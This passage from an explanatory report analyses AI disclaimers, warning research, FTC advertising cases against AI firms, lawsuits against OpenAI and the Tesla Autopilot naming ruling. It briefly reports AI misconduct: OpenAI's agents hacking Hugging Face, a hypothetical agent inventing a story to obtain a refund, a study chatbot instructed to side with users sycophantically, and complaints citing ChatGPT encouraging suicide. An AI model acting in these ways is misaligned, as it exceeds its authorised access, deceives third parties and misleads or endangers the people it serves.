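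The decline is real but easy to overstate. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions. Patients asking which medicines to stop before an operation therefore got almost no disclaimers even in 2022. The researchers also used the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice an app displays around the answer.

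The study's figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded advice to see a professional from their definition, and including it gives almost the opposite impression. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to see a professional, at least if the symptoms continued, and the advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so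 neither study measures what chatbots do now.

Advice to see a doctor, such as "go to the emergency department now," is probably more useful to the patient than "I am an AI," because she can act on the advice and already knows she is using an AI.

### Do warnings reduce over-reliance?

A good warning should make people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The researchers then showed them advice from GPT-4o, chosen so that about half was good and half was bad, and let them change their answers.

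One group saw a sentence at the end of the advice reminding them to verify it. On the logic questions, they followed good advice more often and bad advice less often than people who saw no reminder, but the reminder brought no improvement on the jars. Another group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted in red. They resisted bad advice better on the logic questions, but also seemed to reject more good advice, although that difference could have been chance. Most participants finished in about ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would respond after approving hundreds of forms. Bo and colleagues caution that the reminder might lose its effect over time.

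*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. In it, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take each person's side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" slightly reduced people's trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

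The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how sure people were that they were right. Flattery may also be harder to resist than a factual error, because people want to believe it. Still, the experiment gives regulators and developers reason to be wary of judging a label by whether users say they trust the product less.

Changing the wording of the answer itself seems to have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". An agent could express doubt about one procedure code and not the rest of the form. That helps only if the agent is more doubtful when it is wrong. Customers would ignore its good work if it expressed doubt about everything, and they would believe its mistakes if it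 stated them confidently.

General advice to be sceptical seems to do little. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to distrust the AI and check each piece of advice, which helped in only one of four experiments. Making people stop and think worked better in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, though students whose task included a reflection step still accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students without it. A reflection step is also closer to a design change than to a warning.

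The evidence on warnings about health advice is mixed. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), some users of a voice assistant said its spoken disclaimer was obvious, confusing or just a way for the company to cover itself. Yet people who heard the disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, as Reis and colleagues note, so a warning can work even if it annoys people. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether 115 people said they would seek a second opinion. That study can't settle much, because the scenarios were hypothetical and the disclaimers varied in wording and strength.

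### Terms of service as warnings

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI set for businesses using their models. All five companies supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. Most limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price paid. Developers have since revised their terms, so the comparison does not show what customers accept today.

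Chatbots also display short standing notices. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that ChatGPT's has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Neither this notice nor an "as is" clause does well on the ordinary tests of an adequate warning.

| Test | "As is" clause | Standing notice in a chatbot | Message before the paperwork agent submits |
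|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No particular danger; the buyer accepts all faults | Mistakes in general | A wrong procedure code and a possible refusal |
| Prominence | Part of a long legal document | Visible, but the same every time | On the screen that the user needs in order to continue |
| Timing | When the customer signs up | At all times, whatever the risk | When she can still correct the form |
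| Audience | The account holder or the business buying access | Anyone looking at the chat | The person approving the form |

The standing notice suits an agent even less than a chatbot, since the user may not be looking at a screen while the agent works. It also depends on users checking the output. In studies of people who search for information with a language model, few look at the evidence behind the sources it links to, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

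An "as is" clause is meant to decide who bears a loss under the contract, not to warn the user. American courts generally don't let such a clause defeat an injured consumer's product liability claim, and the EU's liability directive forbids contracts that exclude the liability it creates. The clause matters more for a purely financial loss like the knee customer's. It would usually remove the warranties that sales law implies, but a seller can't easily use it to take back an express promise, and "It handles your paperwork" may count as one.

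### The case against more warnings

In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled against a worker who had been badly burned in a propane fire and argued that the supplier's gas cylinders should have carried more detailed warnings. The court pointed out that the main drawback of a longer warning is the time and attention it takes to read, and that every added item weakens the others. These drawbacks are easy to overlook after an accident, when one more sentence of warning looks like a simple precaution.

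People also stop responding to warnings that are usually irrelevant. The FDA gives the example of a user who ignores a message that a device is overheating because earlier alarms were false. It lists reducing the false alarms as the first remedy, ahead of emphasising the warning in the manual. Similarly, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

The direct evidence that AI disclaimers lose their effect in this way is weaker. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that users treat disclaimers as background text, and that some take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. But the study had only 52 participants, and moving the disclaimer or making it bolder had no statistically significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. The testers' behaviour supports the argument better, although they were looking at permission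 requests rather than disclaimers.

These objections favour fewer and more specific warnings, reserved for the irreversible steps that also deserve the strongest design checks. Omitting the other warnings would carry a legal risk, because an injured customer could cite a missing one. The developer's best defence would be a test in which users shown the longer list missed more of the serious errors than users shown the shorter one.

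## Proving a capability claim before advertising it

Good warnings achieve little if the advertising contradicts them, so a developer also has to control its promises. A customer may be able to sue if a promise turns out to be false. A regulator can act earlier, because American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a claim before advertising it.

### When an advertisement becomes a promise

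Ford's printed literature for the Model A described the windshield as shatterproof glass that would not fly or shatter "under the hardest impact". In October 1930 a pebble from a passing car hit the windshield of a Model A in Washington State, and flying glass cost the driver an eye. He had bought the car from a dealer, so Ford argued that it had no contract with him. In *Baxter v. Ford* (1932), the state's supreme court let him sue Ford. Buyers could not check the glass themselves, and the court thought it unjust that a maker could create demand with a false claim and then avoid liability because a dealer had made the sale.

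At the second trial Ford offered evidence that nobody made a better windshield. The judge excluded it, and in 1934 the supreme court agreed that it was irrelevant, since Ford had promised glass that wouldn't shatter, not just the best glass available. A claim can therefore expose a maker to more liability than the product would alone. A maker accused of a defective design can often answer that no safer design was feasible, but under *Baxter*, a developer that advertised its agent as never missing a deadline could not defend itself by showing that rival agents miss more.

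Section 402B of the 1965 Restatement later set out a similar rule. A seller that misrepresents an important fact about its product to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement, even if the seller honestly believed it and had taken care.

The California Supreme Court applied that section in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975). The product was a golf trainer, a ball on an elastic cord, and its label said "Completely safe ball will not hit player." A 13-year-old boy swung too low and caught the cord with his club. The ball looped back and hit him on the head, causing brain damage. The makers argued that "completely safe" was only their opinion, and that the trainer was safe for anyone who hit the ball properly. The court rejected both arguments. The label described a characteristic of the product without any condition about skill, and the makers were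 selling to beginners, who often mishit the ball.

An agent developer would be most tempted to use the second argument. The developer might say that "It handles your paperwork" is true for customers who give clear instructions and check the result. But the advertisement doesn't mention those conditions, and it appeals mainly to people who find paperwork difficult.

The knee customer could not recover her $9,000 under section 402B or *Hauter*, because the rule covers only physical harm. She would have to rely on an express warranty, if her subscription counts as goods, or on her state's consumer protection statute. Many such statutes let buyers sue over deceptive claims that cost them money. On the warranty claim, a California court would presume that the developer's factual statements were part of the bargain unless the developer proved otherwise.

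Under any of these rules, the developer's first defence would probably be puffery. Courts treat a statement as puffery if nobody could check it and no sensible buyer would rely on it. A statement is more likely to count as fact if it is specific and measurable, and if buyers can't easily judge the product themselves. Context can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside misleading comparisons of the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected customers' buying decisions.

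OpenAI's marketing statements fall at several points between puffery and factual claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company quotes a July 2025 blog post in which OpenAI said ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. That is a factual claim because it names a kind of task and compares the agent with humans. OpenAI also said in the post that users could "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". "Effortlessly" is vague, but it is easy to check whether the agent books the right flight. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is the hardest to classify. Nobody takes "team" literally, but examiners routinely test levels of expertise, so OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the puffery defence.

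### How the FTC judges a claim

The FTC first considers an advertisement's net impression, which is what its words, pictures and product name together convey to a reasonable consumer. If the ad targets a particular group, such as elderly people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

An advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and stressed the calcium. The milk figure was correct, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. A developer may truthfully report that its agent completed 90% of the tasks in a published test, but if the advertisement shows a family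 sorting out its bills, viewers may conclude that the agent will handle 90% of their own bills correctly.

Next, the FTC considers whether the claim is material to consumers' choices. It presumes that express claims are material, along with claims about health, safety, cost or the product's main purpose. This presumption gives the FTC a large advantage over a private plaintiff like Pizza Hut. Almost any statement about which tasks an AI agent can do would be presumed material.

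The agency then examines the evidence the company held when it made the claim. If the advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as "tests show 98% accuracy", the company must have at least that proof. Otherwise it needs a "reasonable basis", and how much evidence that takes depends on six factors, which the FTC developed from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy:

- the type of product
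- the type of claim
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the consequences if it is false
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors favor requiring real testing before a developer claims that its agent files insurance forms correctly. A customer can't easily tell whether a procedure code is right, a wrong one can cost her thousands of dollars, and the developer can test its own agent on forms fairly cheaply. The benefits of a true claim weigh against requiring such testing, because people who struggle with forms would gain from hearing about an agent that works. Expert opinion is the least settled factor, since the field has no agreed test for paperwork.

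Courts sometimes limit how much proof the FTC can require. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), an appeals court agreed that a pomegranate juice seller needed a randomized trial before claiming that its juice treated or prevented disease, but rejected a blanket requirement of two trials.

Evidence that a company gathers after an advertisement runs doesn't make the earlier claim lawful, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing.

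### Cases about AI claims

No AI company is exempt from these rules. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls this a settled principle and cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado. The table adds two more FTC cases and one brought by the Texas attorney general, with the regulators' allegations in the third column.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence, according to the regulator | Outcome |
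|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, online legal service | "The world's first robot lawyer", a substitute for a human one | The company never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's, and hired no lawyers to check it | Paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | Independent testing on general text found 53% | Must hold reliable evidence for accuracy claims and email its customers |
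| Evolv, weapons scanner | Finds weapons and ignores harmless items | The scanner missed a seven-inch knife at a school but set off alarms for laptops and water bottles | May not make unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | No racial or gender bias; trained on millions of faces | The company used the faces of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies | Must test before making claims about accuracy or bias |
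| accessiBe, website plug-in | Makes any website meet accessibility standards | Menus, headings and images often still fell short | Paid $1 million |
| Air AI, telephone agent | Replaces human sales and service staff, and earns buyers large sums | Some buyers lost as much as $250,000 | The FTC sued in August 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Must explain how it defines and calculates such figures; paid nothing and denied wrongdoing |

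Workado's case is more instructive than DoNotPay's because Workado had a working product. According to the FTC, the company told customers that it had developed its detector with a wide range of material, but it had tuned the underlying model for academic writing. A high score on essays is poor evidence of how well a detector handles marketing copy, and 53% accuracy is little better than guessing if half of the texts come from AI. A developer that tests its agent on tidy, typed forms and then advertises it for "paperwork" would similarly be claiming more than its tests support.

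Evolv's claim covered both detecting weapons and avoiding false alarms, and a scanner can easily do either alone by sounding an alarm for everybody or for nobody. After a student was stabbed with the undetected knife, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC says half of its alarms were then false. An advertiser that promises both qualities needs evidence that the product delivers them at the same setting. A developer that calls its agent both accurate and independent needs the same kind of evidence, because an agent that hands every difficult form back to the customer can avoid many mistakes but is hardly independent.

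The central issue in the Pieces case was definitions. A "severe hallucination" rate depends on what counts as a hallucination, which ones count as severe, and who looks for them, because an error that doctors don't notice isn't counted. Even with clear definitions, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before it could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

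Many of the misled customers in these cases were businesses and schools. Cox Media Group also misled businesses, marketing its "Active Listening" service to advertisers as AI that could pick up consumers' conversations through their devices. The FTC's orders in the Cox matter became final in August 2026 and totaled $930,000. A deployer that relies on a developer's accuracy figures when buying an agent may therefore benefit from these rules as well as have to obey them.

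These cases are weaker precedents than their number suggests, because most settled before a judge decided whether the evidence was adequate. The sums are also small for the technology industry, partly because the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) took away the agency's main route to winning refunds in court. An order governing future claims would probably matter more to a large developer, since each violation could bring substantial penalties.

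### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature that wrote customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. It did not allege that Rytr had exaggerated what the service could do. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, set the settlement order aside.

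The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. It recognises at least three ways this can happen: the supplier provides sellers with deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to deceive. The FTC concluded that Rytr's case fitted none of these. Rytr had written no deceptive advertisements, and its service had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a real customer to edit. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew, or should have known, that users were deceiving people with them.

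The unfairness charge failed for a related reason. An unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The agency said the complaint showed no injury and gave no evidence for its claim that the service had almost no legitimate use.

The point about missing evidence is more persuasive than the comparison FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made alongside it. Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, argued that the theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or billboards. But unlike a pencil, Rytr's service could itself write a detailed, genuine-sounding false review with very little effort from the user. The reversal also had a political purpose. The White House had told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation, and the agency cited that instruction as well as the law.

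The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power, particularly against tools with both lawful and unlawful uses (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). This requirement would protect the developer of a general-purpose agent from an FTC case based only on the possibility that somebody will commit fraud with it. The protection would weaken if the developer's own staff flagged an account that was sending fake invoices and left it running, because the developer would then have reason to know about the fraud.

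The order doesn't extend to overclaiming. In it, the FTC says it will continue to hold companies accountable if they deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example. The order also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state courts, where foreseeable misuse can still support a product liability claim. Later commissioners could return to the 2024 position.

Ferguson's more recent remarks concern agents that act on a company's own instructions. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, he said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* traces the chairman's path from the Rytr dissent to this position. The two are consistent if whoever gave the instruction is responsible, since Rytr's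 customers asked for the reviews and OpenAI ran its own tests. This principle is less helpful when a customer gives a harmless instruction, such as "get me a refund", and the agent invents a story to get one.

### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader theory of deception. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies' own marketing has led consumers to expect the best and most reliable answer that the technology and the company's resources allow, so a company that steers its model away from a correct answer without telling users may have deceived them. An ordinary hallucination falls outside this theory because the company was aiming for the right answer.

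The FTC's summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) applies the theory even to companies that steer their models to obey a state law, and names Colorado's AI Act. A company could avoid the problem by being truthful about its model's aims, which would require making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of what consumers asked for or would expect.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. The article points out that in 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself. It also describes a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook and promises to tell users the truth. Under the proposal,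 that chatbot could face charges for giving religious answers.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC has misunderstood both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers choose which answers to reward during training, and for many questions no neutral choice exists, so they aren't distorting a model that started out accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* adds that the FTC wrongly treats work against bias as a loss of accuracy. Correcting a hiring model that underrates qualified women makes it more accurate. Noble and Tsukayama's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) urges the agency to withdraw its proposed policy statement because the government may not make itself the judge of truth.

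Under ordinary advertising principles, the weak point is showing that the marketing made the supposed promise. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned deceptive claims about the use of AI, and that the agency must still show a material misrepresentation. Workado promised 98% accuracy, but a company that calls its chatbot "helpful" has promised much less, and it is hard to say which answers would break that promise.

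The theory is more convincing when a company steers customers for money. Suppose a developer advertises an agent that finds the cheapest hotel, but trains it to prefer hotels that pay a commission. The customer can't see the preference, and it costs her money. But that case needs no new policy statement, because the claim that the agent finds the cheapest hotel would be false.

Comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the official record still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the agency reads the existing statute, and a court could disagree.

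### The FTC inquiry and the states' suits against OpenAI

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official said the agency also planned to demand information from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Security incidents prompted much of the urgency, but the inquiry also covers advertising. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC is using them to gather evidence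 and has accused neither company of deception.

On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also say that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and they raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes. The eight suits shouldn't count as independent investigations, because the states share lawyers and large passages of the complaints are identical.

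The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction would go far beyond the usual remedy for a misleading advertisement, which is to stop running it.

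OpenAI's published response deals mostly with children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its safeguards for teenagers and its reminders to take breaks, and said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI also said it would work with states on industry-wide policies. None of these statements addresses whether OpenAI had evidence for calling ChatGPT reliable.

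Florida's suit, filed in June, shows in more detail how a state might try to prove the reliability charge. The complaint describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnoses mechanical problems and handles human resources for a family tamale business. Florida alleges that none of them discloses that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The advertisements support the state's reading better than the word "reliable" does, because they show ChatGPT succeeding at particular tasks.

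The state's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is a poorer match. Florida cites an international study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. That is little evidence of how well ChatGPT handles farm records or mechanical problems. Florida is vulnerable to the objection that defeated Workado's 98% figure, that performance on one kind of task doesn't establish performance on another.

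The state may not need the study, however. Under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and under the FTC's approach a claim can be deceptive because the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. If the court adopts that approach, the important documents will be the dated records of OpenAI's own tests of the advertised tasks.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

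### What evidence does a broad claim about an agent need?

Developers usually have plenty of benchmark results, but these can be a poor guide to how well an agent does useful work. Suppose two agents roughly tie on an index of published benchmarks. An accounting firm then gives both the same jobs from its own files and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. One agent averages 80% and the other 60%. Neither fully meets the standard, though the better agent matches the temporary staff the firm hires to sort receipts.

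The firm's results wouldn't show which agent fills in insurance forms better, because that is a different task. But the index would be weak evidence for an advertiser's claim that the two agents were equally good at office work, since it didn't show a 20-point difference in the work this customer needed. The choice of human comparison also matters. An advertiser would have some support for calling the better agent "as good as a temp at sorting receipts" but none for calling it "as good as an employee."

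An agent's developer has to work out what customers will take an advertisement to mean and test that claim. Small changes in wording can alter the evidence the developer needs.

| Claim | What a reasonable customer may understand | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| "It drafts your insurance claims. You check and send them." | The drafts are good enough to be worth checking | Error rates on a representative range of real forms, and a test of whether customers notice the errors |
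| "It files your insurance claims." | She can leave the job to the agent | Results of complete claims, including refusals, with as little checking as customers really do |
| "It handles your paperwork." | The same is true of tax, benefits, pensions and school forms | Results for each common type of paperwork, with separate results where an error is costly |
| "It does what a good assistant would do." | The agent is about as dependable as a competent person | A comparison with human assistants on a sample of the same jobs |

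Testing the model alone is not enough for the second row. If the developer's engineers read every form during testing, they will catch mistakes that customers would approve. The test should include ordinary users, the real website and the permissions that customers usually grant. It should also use the version on sale, since a good result for an earlier version may not hold for its replacement.

An average success rate can mislead when a claim covers many kinds of task. An agent might complete 95% of paperwork correctly because most of it is address changes and appointment forms, and still get a third of insurance appeals wrong. A customer with an appeal would learn almost nothing useful from the 95%. The developer should either publish the success rate for appeals alongside the average or leave appeals out of the advertisement.

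A developer would be partly right to object that nobody can test every task customers might delegate, so a strict rule would forbid honest advertising of the feature that makes the product valuable. The FTC's six factors include the cost of evidence and the benefits of a truthful claim, and they don't require a test of every task. Tests on a well-chosen sample of the jobs customers actually give the agent could support a general claim about everyday use, and the developer can draw that sample from its logs.

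But sampling supports claims only about tasks like those in the sample, and "anything" also includes the rare tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. A developer that hasn't tested its agent on pension choices can still show it sorting receipts, describe the test results and say which jobs it hasn't tried. The developer would have much more trouble justifying an advertisement that tells customers to hand over their affairs and stop thinking about them.

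## Naming a product that only partly automates a task

A developer also makes a claim when it chooses a name for its agent. Customers see the name more often than any advertisement, and a name of two or three words is too short to state any conditions. The longest legal dispute over such a name concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, which Tesla sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers class this as Level 2 on a scale of 0 to 5.

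### California's case against Tesla

Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving in 2016. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers as well as drivers, began investigating them in May 2021. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) lists four statements from Tesla's marketing. Two are the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In the third, Tesla said it had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth describes a car that looks up its owner's next appointment, drives there and parks itself after she gets out.

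The DMV alleged that these names amounted to a claim to buyers that the cars would drive themselves. Tesla had published a disclaimer saying that the features "require active driver supervision", but the department argued that this contradicted the names and did not cure the violation. The DMV relied mainly on a section of the state's Vehicle Code that forbids untrue or misleading statements in vehicle advertising. California's legislature removed the word "intentionally" from that section in 1970, according to the Supreme Court of California, so the department didn't have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone.

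Tesla failed to get the case dismissed in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard five days of evidence in July 2025. That November, she proposed a decision against Tesla on both names, for different reasons.

Cox found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false. Tesla had long said that the word refers to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. But she concluded that a reasonable person could think a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention, and she placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead buyers. She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person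 would take that name literally, even though customers had paid $8,000 to $15,000 for the feature. Tesla also defended the line about trips with no action required as a statement of future intent, but Cox answered that the company had written it in the present tense.

She proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended. Buyers received no restitution because Cox had decided that the case had not established any measurable financial loss.

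In January 2026 Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It renamed the basic feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), and began consistently using the label "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which it had introduced more than two years earlier. On 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either license.

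Somewhat oddly, Tesla had to give up the name that Cox considered ambiguous but still uses the one she considered false, with a word in brackets after it. American law has some preference for qualifying a name over banning it. In *Jacob Siegel v. FTC* (1946), the FTC had ordered a company to stop calling its coats "Alpacuna" because they contained no vicuña. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the agency could consider whether added words would prevent the deception. A label reading "contains no vicuña" clarifies something that the name leaves open. It is harder for "Supervised" to prevent deception, because it has to contradict most of "Full Self-Driving". But unlike small print, the qualifier is part of the name, so anyone who reads the name also reads the qualifier.

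### Tesla's challenge

On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the finding. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. The finding stands unless the court does so. Even after complying, Tesla has good reason to contest the finding, because people injured in crashes could cite it against the company.

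Tesla argues that the state waited too long. In a 2023 filing, the company said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval" of names that the department had known about since 2014 and 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*. The Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, had also written to the department that Tesla's marketing made it reasonable for owners to believe that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The delay would be a good reason not to fine Tesla for the early years, but it is a weak reason to let the company keep using the names, because the department's silence didn't inform people buying a Tesla in 2025 about what the car could do.

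Tesla also says the DMV never proved anyone was confused. After the decision, the company wrote on X that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes Cox's reply that the department's authority doesn't depend on evidence that an advertisement "actually has deceived or harmed any person". The FTC's authority doesn't depend on such evidence either.

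Cox did consider surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims, which gave her some evidence of what they believed. One survey may have weakened Tesla's case. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, a poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla and doesn't give the poll's questions or sample. If the figure is sound, it would matter under the FTC's policy, which treats a claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

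The company's point about disclosures is stronger. Tesla says nobody can buy or use the features without repeated warnings that the car isn't autonomous, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. A buyer who has read several such warnings is less likely to be misled than someone who knows only the name. But the warnings come after the name has attracted the buyer, and the FTC has long held that a misleading first contact can be unlawful even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A friend who borrows the car may also know the name but not the warnings.

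Tesla also argues in the suit that the order is unconstitutional, according to VCPost's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026). In 2023 it had argued that California's rules restricted speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading". The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the constitutional dispute over "Full Self-Driving" is mostly about whether the name misleads. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Supreme Court even let Texas ban optometrists from practising under trade names, partly because such names mean little by themselves and can easily mislead.

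Tesla has a better constitutional argument about "Autopilot". The Supreme Court said in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that states may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if a company could present it in a way that doesn't deceive. Cox found "Autopilot" ambiguous, so Tesla could ask why it had to drop that name when adding a qualifier made "Full Self-Driving" acceptable.

### Experiments on names

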